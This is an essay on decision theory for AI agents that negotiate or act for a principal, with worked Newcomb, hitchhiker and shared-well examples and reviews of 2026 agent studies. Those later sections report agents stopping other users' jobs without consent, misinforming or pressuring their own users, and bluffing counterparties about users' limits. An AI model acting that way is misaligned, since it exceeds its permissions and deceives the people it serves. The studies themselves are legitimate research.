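# Decision theory in AI agents that act for someone else

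## Principals, agents and three theories of rational choice

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well when the results are uncertain. Its textbook cases mostly concern people who choose for themselves, but AI systems now often buy things, negotiate and make promises on a user's behalf, and the gains and losses fall on the user. Economists call someone who acts for another an agent, and the person or organisation they act for the principal. With an AI agent, the principal is the person or company that set the task. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, such as a seller or the seller's own AI agent.

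Decision theorists disagree about what makes one option better than another, but the leading theories usually recommend the same act. They recommend different acts in some dealings, especially where a counterparty has tried to predict what the agent will do. Whatever the agent does in those dealings will fit some theories and not others, even if its principal has never heard of the dispute.

### Trying to do what someone wants

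Intent alignment is a widely shared aim for AI systems. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined an AI system as aligned in this sense when it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. He compares such a system to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer and still gets things wrong. Suppose the assistant buys apples, thinking the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant made a mistake but was still aligned, because the goal was to get what the employer wanted. Better information would improve the assistant's work without making the assistant more aligned. An aligned agent also has to judge when to ask, weighing the importance of the choice against the nuisance of the question.

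Christiano thought the phrase "what the operator wants" was even more troublesome than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the problem. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and called faithfulness to human intent the foundation, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

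The employer has a preference between apples and oranges, and an assistant could learn it by asking. Decision theory is a harder case. Two assistants who agree on all the employer's preferences and every fact of the situation could still choose differently, because they weigh options by different rules.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The numbers here follow *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group.

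A chooser faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and its forecasts of such choices have been right 99% of the time. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the chooser would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the chooser would take both. The predictor has since gone away, and the chooser knows all of this.

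| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both tell the chooser to maximise expected utility, that is, to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. They disagree about which probability to use. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of a state of the world *s*, given that the agent performs the act *a*:

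EDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here U(*a*, *s*) is the value of doing *a* when *s* holds, and the sum runs over all the possible states. Put loosely, the best act is the one that would be the best news. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so the two options come out like this:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

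An EDT agent takes one box. With these prizes, it would do so even if the predictor were barely better than chance, as long as its accuracy exceeded 50.05%.

CDT asks instead how likely *s* would be to come about if the agent were to do *a*:

CDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*a* > *s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

The expression *a* > *s* stands for the conditional "if the agent did *a*, then *s* would obtain". The forecast lies in the past and nothing the chooser does now can affect it, so its probability is the same on both rows of the table. Call the chance that the opaque box is full *p*:

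One box: *p* × $1,000,000

Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever *p* is. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can also concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that before the forecast it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is still a mistake when the time comes to choose.

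In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, without needing a predictor. Each twin, alone in a room, either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These payoffs match the table above, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. A CDT agent defects because its choice cannot affect the other twin's. An EDT agent cooperates because its own cooperation is strong evidence that its twin will cooperate too. For a software agent, a second copy of the same program can serve as a real twin. Decision theorists call a choice Newcomb-like when the act is evidence about something it does not cause.

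### Parfit's hitchhiker and updateless reasoning

EDT and CDT both evaluate acts in light of everything the agent now knows. A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how much an agent can lose by doing this.

A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city, on condition that the traveller visits a cash machine on arrival and hands over $1,000. The driver cannot enforce this afterwards but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The traveller values survival at the equivalent of $1,000,000.

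Suppose the lift has taken place and the traveller is at the cash machine. On CDT, the traveller should walk away, because paying now causes a loss of $1,000 and no gain. EDT also recommends walking away, because the traveller already knows about the rescue, so paying is no longer evidence for it and indicates only the loss of $1,000. (EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem only because the chooser cannot see inside. If both boxes were transparent and full, it would recommend taking both.) A traveller who follows either theory and foresees this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver, who notices, leaves without them.

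Updateless reasoning avoids the trap by evaluating policies in place of single acts. A policy is a rule that fixes an act for every situation the agent might face, and the updateless agent follows the one that looked best before its present observations came in. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a policy *f* as:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Each *E* is a way events might unfold, U(*E*) is its value, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* on the supposition that the agent runs *f*. The agent works out the highest-scoring policy before any observation arrives. When one arrives, the agent does what that policy prescribes without recalculating.

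Two policies matter to the traveller. Assume that the driver errs 1% of the time in either direction.

Pay on arrival: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 in expected cost

Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 in expected cost

So the updateless traveller pays, even though it knows that the money no longer buys anything. The name "updateless" is slightly misleading, because such an agent does respond to what it sees. Its policy can prescribe one act in the desert and another in the city, but it does not rank the policies again once it has seen how things turned out.

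A CDT or EDT agent that foresaw being stranded in the desert would sign a contract forcing it to pay. Binding oneself in advance is valuable under all three theories. But if there was no contract, or no warning, only the updateless agent acts as it would have bound itself to act.

Most people feel that the traveller should pay, but it is hard to know how much weight to give that feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the case with the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor fills the second box only if it foresees that the chooser, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. They argue that the two problems are equivalent, yet the common view is that a sensible person takes both boxes and pays the driver. One explanation they offer is that the desert story has moral overtones, since refusing to pay means cheating someone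 who saved your life. This makes it harder to infer a principal's decision theory from the principal's reactions, because a principal who says "of course you pay the driver" may only be expressing a view about keeping promises.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares use these cases to argue for a theory of their own. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. They compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and neither one causes the other's answer. The contrast with CDT is easiest to see in their notation, where "do" is an operator that sets one variable and lets the change spread only to whatever depends on it:

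CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(act = *a*)]

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(output of the decision procedure = *a*)]

V is the value of the outcome and E is its expectation. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same expected values as evidential decision theory (EDT), $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. FDT therefore recommends taking one box. It also recommends paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

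FDT and EDT disagree about correlations that don't come from anyone modelling the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The simple form of EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking, since the lesion is not a forecast of anybody's reasoning. Some defenders of EDT answer that a person who feels the craving already has this evidence, so smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this repair has a drawback, since the version of EDT that recommends smoking also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

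Researchers disagree about whether FDT is an updateless theory. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Rob Bensinger says that he and his colleagues meant "FDT" as an umbrella term for approaches in the updateless family. Abram Demski says that FDT may or may not be updateless. Scott Garrabrant divides the question into three separate choices. An agent can identify with its physical act or with its algorithm, it can use causal or conditional probabilities, and it can evaluate its options with or without its latest observations. Garrabrant considers identifying with the algorithm central to FDT. An agent could do this and still update on everything it observes. Such an agent would cooperate with a twin, but it would refuse to pay after losing a coin toss, even if a predictor would have rewarded its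 willingness to pay had the coin landed the other way.

FDT is also incomplete. To apply its formula, an agent needs to know what depends on the output of its decision procedure, and nobody has a general method for working that out. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

### Who holds which view, and when it matters

According to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, CDT is the dominant theory among working decision theorists. Robert Stalnaker suggested its formula with conditionals in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978. Brian Skyrms, Lewis and James Joyce later produced their own versions. EDT, the traditional rival, uses a formula that Richard Jeffrey made rigorous. The philosophers Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich, and Caspar Hare with Brian Hedden have argued for taking one box.

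Updateless reasoning developed mostly outside philosophy departments. Wei Dai set it out in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong in which Dai has the reader imagine being an AI with access to its own source code. Its supporters still come largely from that forum and from MIRI, and Demski considers updatelessness a live debate even there. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, suggests that the advice sounds less strange as a way of cooperating with one's past self than as a theory of rational choice. Which theory is correct remains in dispute.

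The three theories agree on most everyday choices. A student who studies is more likely to pass because studying helps cause passing, so the conditional probability and the causal one coincide, and every theory gives the same advice. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the three formulas agree whenever everything correlated with the act, apart from the decision procedure behind it, is correlated because the act causes it. An AI agent that compares flight prices or reorders printer paper is nearly always in this position.

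EDT and CDT may recommend the same choice even when a predictor is involved. Demski argues in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that an experienced EDT agent will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it can foresee its own choice at least as well as the predictor can, because choosing then gives it no new evidence about the prediction. On that argument, the cases to watch for are those in which the other party can predict the agent's choice better than the agent can.

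## How an ordinary delegated task forces a choice of decision theory

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) describes tasks such as disputing a refund, negotiating a medical bill or selling a bicycle, in which a person gives an AI agent private information and the authority to make binding deals. The person then has to live with the result. In some tasks that look just as ordinary, decision theories recommend different actions.

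### Two agents at one well

Two farmers share a well, and each has an AI agent that sets the pump for the season. The agents are copies of one model. Neither can see what the other does until the season is over, and they cannot make a binding agreement. Each farmer has asked for as much water as possible. The table shows the units of water that reach one farmer's fields, and the neighbour's table is the same with the roles swapped.

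| | Neighbour's agent restrains | Neighbour's agent overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 50 | 10 |
| Overdraw | 80 | 30 |

This is the twin prisoner's dilemma with water in place of money. Neither agent's setting affects the other's, so a CDT agent treats the chance that the neighbour's agent restrains as fixed. Call it *q*:

Restrain: 50*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 40*q*

Overdraw: 80*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 50*q*

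Overdrawing is better by 20 + 10*q*, so the CDT agent overdraws whatever *q* is. Its copy does the same, and each farmer gets 30.

An EDT agent treats its own act as evidence about its copy. Let *p* be the chance that the copy acts alike, whichever act that is:

Restrain: 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 40*p*

Overdraw: 30*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 50*p*

Restraint and overdrawing have equal expected yields when *p* is 7/9, or about 0.78. At 0.9 the EDT agent expects 46 units from restraint and 35 from overdrawing, so it chooses restraint. At 0.7 it expects 38 and 45, so it overdraws. The threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the Newcomb threshold as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the small prize divided by the large one. The well has a higher threshold because the gain from overdrawing is large compared with what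 the farmers gain from mutual restraint, while a thousand dollars is small compared with a million.

An updateless agent compares policies. If both copies run the policy it picks, "restrain" brings each farmer 50 units and "overdraw" brings each 30, so it restrains. Randomizing would not help, because if both copies independently restrain with probability *x*, each farmer expects 30 + 30*x* − 10*x*² units, which is highest when *x* is 1.

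*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that choosing a policy is not enough to make an agent cooperate with its twin. An updateless agent that counts only physical causes assumes it cannot affect its copy's policy, so it overdraws. To hold back, the agent must also treat its own policy as evidence of the copy's or, as FDT does, as determining it.

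Lewis would overdraw no matter how similar the two agents were. José Luis Bermúdez has disputed Lewis's claim that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends the claim. The farmers' problem doesn't depend on who is right, since the calculations above use only the water table.

### Taking a stand by acting

An agent makes a decision-theoretic commitment when it acts in a way that favors one of these theories over the others, whether or not anyone chose that theory. Such a commitment is easy to confuse with several other things that affect what an agent does.

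The numbers in the table depend on the agent's values. If an agent cared about the neighbour's crops as much as its own farmer's, it would add the two farmers' water together and get 100 units if both agents show restraint, 90 if only one does and 60 if neither does. Restraint would then be better whatever the neighbour's agent did, and every theory would recommend it.

An agent's beliefs determine *p*, so two EDT agents can act differently because one puts *p* at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. A CDT agent and an EDT agent can act differently even if both put *p* at 0.9, and no further fact about the well would resolve their disagreement.

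An attitude to risk is how heavily someone weighs bad outcomes against good ones. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) studied how to match AI agents to their users' attitudes to risk. Caution would not make a CDT agent show restraint at the well, because overdrawing yields more in both columns. It would shift the threshold for an EDT agent slightly. If the water's value to the farmer is the square root of its amount, so that each extra unit matters less, the threshold rises from 0.778 to 0.784.

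In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tracked a negotiating tactic in which an agent presents its user's mild preference as a fixed limit. If the tactic works, it does so by causing the counterparty to concede, so a CDT agent and an EDT agent could both use it for the same reason.

An agent arguably cannot avoid a decision-theoretic commitment, because the theories recommend different acts for some delegated tasks, and whatever the agent does then agrees with some theories and conflicts with others. Leaving the pump at last year's setting is also a choice. The instruction to get as much water as possible does not settle which act to choose, because the theories disagree about which one would do that. The farmer's known wishes do not settle it either, if the farmer has never thought about the question.

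### When causal reasons are enough

Neighbours usually deal with each other more than once. Suppose the agents set the pumps every season, with no known last season, and the neighbour's agent restrains until it sees an overdraw and then overdraws for good. Let *d* be the weight of next season's water relative to this season's. A CDT agent restrains if

50/(1 − *d*) ≥ 80 + 30*d*/(1 − *d*)

which holds when *d* is at least 0.6. Here restraint needs no special theory, only a neighbour who notices and some patience. Reputation gives the same kind of reason when future counterparties will hear what the agent did. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) applies this result to Newcomb's problem itself, and recommends one box if the problem repeats indefinitely and both boxes if it comes up once.

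This removes a large share of everyday cases. The remaining cases are dealings in which the parties won't meet again or nobody will find out, such as a one-off sale or the last season of a lease. Among people, the other party in these dealings is hardly ever a near-duplicate. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such problems more often, because others can copy or inspect their code and weights.

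The theories also agree when the copies are not alike enough, which Lewis noted happens if the two players differ too much or tend to choose at random. Two agents that run the same model still read different prompts from different farmers, and this can make their choices much less alike. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between options to complete eight jobs. In some groups every agent received the same number, and in others each agent received a different one. With the model Sol, the agents requested option A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Yet groups with different numbers completed 7.25 jobs on average, against 5.12 for groups with a common number. The difference must come from how closely the choices within each group matched.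 Agents running another model, Haiku, chose A in every condition.

So the value of *p* depends on the model and on what each copy has just read, and an agent at the well would have to estimate it. Signals of similarity may also change what a model does, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that they can induce cooperation.

### An act can fit several theories

An agent that holds back at the well may not be following any decision theory. It may have a habit of sharing, or it may have misread the table. Even if it reasons from a theory, one act won't identify which. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish six theories, according to whether an agent reasons evidentially, causally or functionally and whether it updates on what it observes. Four of the six cooperate with a twin. Watching the same agent in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent would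 narrow the possibilities to one or two.

Given an agent's values and beliefs, an act rules out some decision theories, but it does not show that the agent follows any theory. An agent could hold back at the well today and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem tomorrow for no consistent reason. It would still not be neutral, because its principal would get what one theory recommends on some days and what another recommends on others, without having chosen either.

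### What separate agents do with a shared resource

If one agent set both pumps, the dilemma would disappear, because the farmers get the most water in total when both restrain. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured how much groups lose when each user has a separate agent instead. They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers waiting to merge code before a deadline, patients who need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends placing a group order or booking. In each setting, they compared a single coordinator with a team of one agent per user, with and without messaging between the agents.

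Teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. In the computing-budget setting, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. In the group orders and bookings, one user made an explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

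These losses reflect failures of attention and initiative rather than CDT agents overdrawing a well. Such failures are mistakes under any decision theory. Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, an agent often checked out before reading the message that contained the request.

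In one result that bears on the argument, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent when the computing budget ran short, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Users had stated only how important their own jobs were, so how an agent treated other users' jobs depended on which model its user happened to have. The interference was not clearly selfish, though, because runs with it usually scored higher for the group as a whole.

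### Whether an instruction would settle it

Paliskara and colleagues also found that instructions can prevent many of these failures. In the clinic scenario, they told every agent to book a same-day visit, to use information it heard from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. Joint success for Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This supports the objection that if the choice matters, the principal can just tell the agent what to do.

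Evidence from bargaining is less encouraging. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees and struck 186 deals in the run that counted. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or, once the researchers adjusted for higher asking prices, on what they sold for. They didn't make purchases cheaper either. The choice of model mattered more. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as seller and paid $2.45 less as buyer. Employees with the weaker model did not seem to notice that they were getting worse deals.

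In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied the same question under tighter control, using 9,840 negotiations between agents running nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller who pays 30 to produce each unit bargains with a buyer who resells it at 60, and only the buyer knows how strong demand is. They take turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. In the main runs, both sides used the same model and reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Although the prompts followed a common design, buyers took on average 40% of the joint gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When models from different companies met, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

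Liang and Xu's result supports the claim that a company's choice of vendor can determine how the gains are divided, even if the company has formed no view on how to divide them. However, a bargaining habit is not a decision theory, and Liang and Xu do not claim to know what causes the differences.

The prompts also told each agent how costly to consider each round of delay. The experimental factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, but this number accounted for 90% of that explained variation. Giving the agent the true number did not always produce the best result. Among buyers whose principal lost little by waiting, the true number was best in 20 of 36 combinations of model and conditions, and buyers running GPT-5-mini did better on average when the prompt overstated the cost of delay. So a principal can steer an agent by setting this number, but still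 has to work out which value serves its interests. Weaker models may also fail to follow a plain instruction. The weakest tier accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, though the prompt told them to refuse.

The agent could also ask the farmer. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and had a language model play the user. Agents that could consult the user earned 13.7% more on average than agents that had the same preferences in writing. Agents gained nothing from consulting a user who only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you". If the farmer answers that way, the agent still has to make the decision. Asking also carries a risk, since agents misinformed or pressured their own users in 14.3% of games.

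Even a clear answer may not solve the problem at the well. If one farmer tells the agent to restrain, it restrains because of an order that the neighbour's agent, its copy, hasn't received. Its restraint is then no longer good evidence of what the copy will do, and the farmer may end up with 10 units. The farmer could preserve the link between the two agents by telling the agent to reach whatever decision it would want its copy to reach, but a farmer who gives that instruction has already chosen something close to FDT.

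Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, proposes a way to avoid choosing a theory in advance. The agent would estimate how good its principal would judge each act to be after ideal reflection, and take the act with the highest expected score. The score would then reflect whatever theory the principal would eventually arrive at. Christiano grants that the agent still has to reason about what its acts lead to, and that this may not suit the way advanced systems work inside. The proposal changes whose judgement the agent relies on, but the agent must still set the pump before the farmer has reflected, using its best guess about what the farmer would conclude.

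## What people's own choices reveal about their decision theory

An agent guessing what the farmer would conclude could start with the farmer's past choices. An agent might learn a principal's decision theory from the principal's choices in Newcomb-like problems, much as a shop learns people's tastes from what they buy. Most of the evidence concerns Newcomb's problem itself. Many philosophers on both sides of the debate take one-boxing (choosing only the opaque box) to express evidential reasoning and two-boxing to express causal reasoning.

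### Surveys and polls

Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer to Newcomb's problem was obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*. Two-boxing had a modest lead in later surveys of philosophers. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 931 philosophers in their 2009 PhilPapers survey, and 31.4% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 21.3% towards one, according to Skeptic Ink's *Biggest ever survey of philosophers results* (2013). The remaining 47.4% included people who skipped the question or did not know the problem. The 2020 survey's shares, 39% for two boxes and 31% for one, exclude those two groups, so the rise in both figures doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

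Decision theorists favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem much more often than philosophy undergraduates do. Of 48 decision theorists surveyed, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). Philosophy undergraduates who took the 2009 survey were almost evenly split, with 18.4% for one box and 16.1% for two (*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*). Training in decision theory may persuade people to take both boxes, or people who already favour both may be more likely to specialise in it.

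Outside philosophy, one box is usually the more popular choice in polls on Newcomb's problem. When *Scientific American* invited its readers to write in about the problem in 1974, 483 of the 652 respondents (74%) chose one box. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, later collected all the polls they could find. It reports that the largest samples came closest to an even split, while two annual surveys of LessWrong readers produced very large majorities for one box. Neither the magazine's respondents nor LessWrong's represent the public well, because both groups chose to respond and much of the case for updateless reasoning first appeared on LessWrong.

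An agent that knew nothing else about its principal could use these shares as starting odds. They would not help much because they are so close to even, and they would change depending on which group the agent assigned its principal to.

### Laboratory versions

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier choices in the session and predicted their next one. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first held 20 points, and the second held 250 or nothing, depending on the prediction. The researchers also told them that 92% of earlier participants who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. Sixty-five per cent took only the second box.

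The prediction program described to the participants did not exist. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives several reasons to doubt that they faced a true Newcomb problem. The stakes were around a dollar, so people may have cared about something other than the money, and they probably spent little time on the question. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is less troubled by the deception. He argues in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that people face Newcomb's problem as long as they believe someone has predicted their choice.

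Two more recent experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* show how much the presentation matters. Participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine has already predicted whether they will accept, and if it predicted a refusal, $1,000,000 is already in their bank account. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to taking one box. In the first version, 84 of 99 people (84.8%) refused. For the second, the experimenters added a sentence explaining that the machine used information it had collected before the show. They also recruited through a different website and asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants had to think about cases in which the machine was wrong. Only 31 of 92 people (33.7%) refused.

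The experimenters suspect that people tend to treat any very strong correlation as causal. They think working through the machine's possible errors weakens that habit by making it clear that the money is either in the account or not. They attribute most of the effect to the extra questions, because Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their program worked and most of their participants still chose one box. But the experimenters made all three changes at once, so the experiments cannot show how much each contributed.

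In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) paid participants real money and used an AI as the supposed predictor. One box held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing, and participants were told nothing about the AI's accuracy. In a study of 601 people, 42% to 45% of those who believed an AI had predicted their choice took only the second box, compared with 15.3% of those who believed a random device had filled it. No decision theory recommends leaving the dollar behind in the random case, so this 15.3% probably misread the task or chose carelessly. If the same share did so in the AI groups, they made up about a third of the people there who took only the second box.

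Naito and Shirado interpret the remaining difference as a shift towards evidential reasoning, but the participants' beliefs fit that interpretation only loosely. By the formula for the Newcomb threshold, an EDT agent facing these prizes takes one box only if it thinks the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which is too low for EDT to recommend taking one box, and one-boxers gave much the same estimates as two-boxers.

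People's choices also depend on who or what makes the prediction. Naito and Shirado gave 303 other people everyday versions of Newcomb's problem, about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and an application on a freelancing site. People chose the equivalent of one box in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI made the prediction and 36.6% when a human expert did. A principal's answer about one kind of counterparty may therefore be a poor guide to their answer about another.

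### The same person in different problems

If people held a decision theory, they should apply it to more than Newcomb's problem. Shafir and Tversky also had people play prisoner's dilemmas. Many competed when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to compete or to cooperate, but cooperated when they did not know it. Shafir and Tversky consider this a failure of reasoning. They argue that someone who would compete whatever they learned about the other player's choice should also compete without learning it.

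If a player in a prisoner's dilemma expects the other to choose as they do, EDT recommends cooperating while the other's move is unknown and defecting once it is known, because the player's own choice is then no longer evidence of the other's. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013) interpret people's choices this way in *Evidential equilibria*, arguing that people in prisoner's dilemmas and elections often treat their own acts as a sign of what others will do.

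Medical cases seem to point in the opposite direction. Schwarz notes that almost everyone thinks the person in the smoking lesion problem should smoke, although Newcomb's problem divides people. The philosopher Dilip Ninan concludes that evidential reasoning was never what drew people to one box, because the two problems have the same structure and people's evidential leanings disappear in the medical one. But if EDT also recommends smoking, as some of its defenders argue, someone who favors both smoking and taking one box could be either a causal reasoner confused by Newcomb's problem or a consistent evidential reasoner.

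Voting records are even harder to interpret. Neal argues that for people who care only about the result, CDT recommends staying at home in a large election. But he grants that this assumption excludes most people's motives. A principal who always votes may see the vote as evidence of what like-minded people will do, or may feel a duty to vote. None of these experiments tested the same people on all three of Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and voting, so it remains unclear how consistent any one person would be.

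### One choice, several explanations

An observer could easily be wrong about which decision theory a one-boxer follows. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz recalls teaching a class in which few of the students who took one box were following EDT. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. They argued that committing oneself to one box makes it likely that the million will be there, which is close to updateless reasoning.

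A one-boxer may also be a causal reasoner who doubts that the prediction is fixed. Ninan argues that anyone facing the problem should have some doubt about this. Let *e* be the probability that the choice determines what is in the opaque box. Under CDT, taking one box then has an expected gain of *e* × $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000, so it is better whenever *e* is above 0.1%.

Three people who all take one box in the standard problem would therefore part ways in other versions of it:

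| Why the person takes one box | Both boxes transparent and full | Small prize raised to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time | Both | One |
| Updateless reasoning, with the same predictor | One | One |
| CDT, with a 1% suspicion that the choice affects the contents | Both | Both |

Varying the small prize in Newcomb's problem helps reveal a person's decision theory only if the observer also knows what the person believes. Suppose the large prize is $1 million, and a principal takes one box until the small prize reaches $50,000 and both boxes from then on. The principal could be following CDT with a 5% suspicion that the choice affects the contents, or following EDT while believing that the predictor is right only 52.5% of the time.

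Two-boxers are just as hard to classify. One commenter on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* suspects that many of them think they can fool the predictor, and says their own answer depends on how the problem is presented. Another commenter takes both boxes for the standard causal reason, which is that the choice can't change what is already in them.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Behind these cases is a general difficulty, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out mathematically. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores what the person does in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. An observer sees only the policy π that results:

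*p*(*R*) = π

The observer wants to infer the person's reward function *R* from their policy π. But any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that would produce that policy whatever the reward. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

When many explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and follows the policy π blindly. In another, the person wants to do exactly what π prescribes at each moment and always succeeds. A realistic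 account has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are in each situation, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that it will be longer. Another account, about as long as the realistic one, gives the person exactly the opposite goals and makes them exactly as bad at pursuing those goals as the real person is good at pursuing their own.

A person's decision theory is part of the planner, as are their beliefs about a predictor. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may want money and follow EDT, may want money and accept CDT but make a mistake, or may follow CDT correctly but dislike seeming greedy. An agent that only had to imitate its principal could ignore these differences, but an agent trying to get what its principal wants cannot, because it should follow the principal's considered way of choosing and leave out the mistakes.

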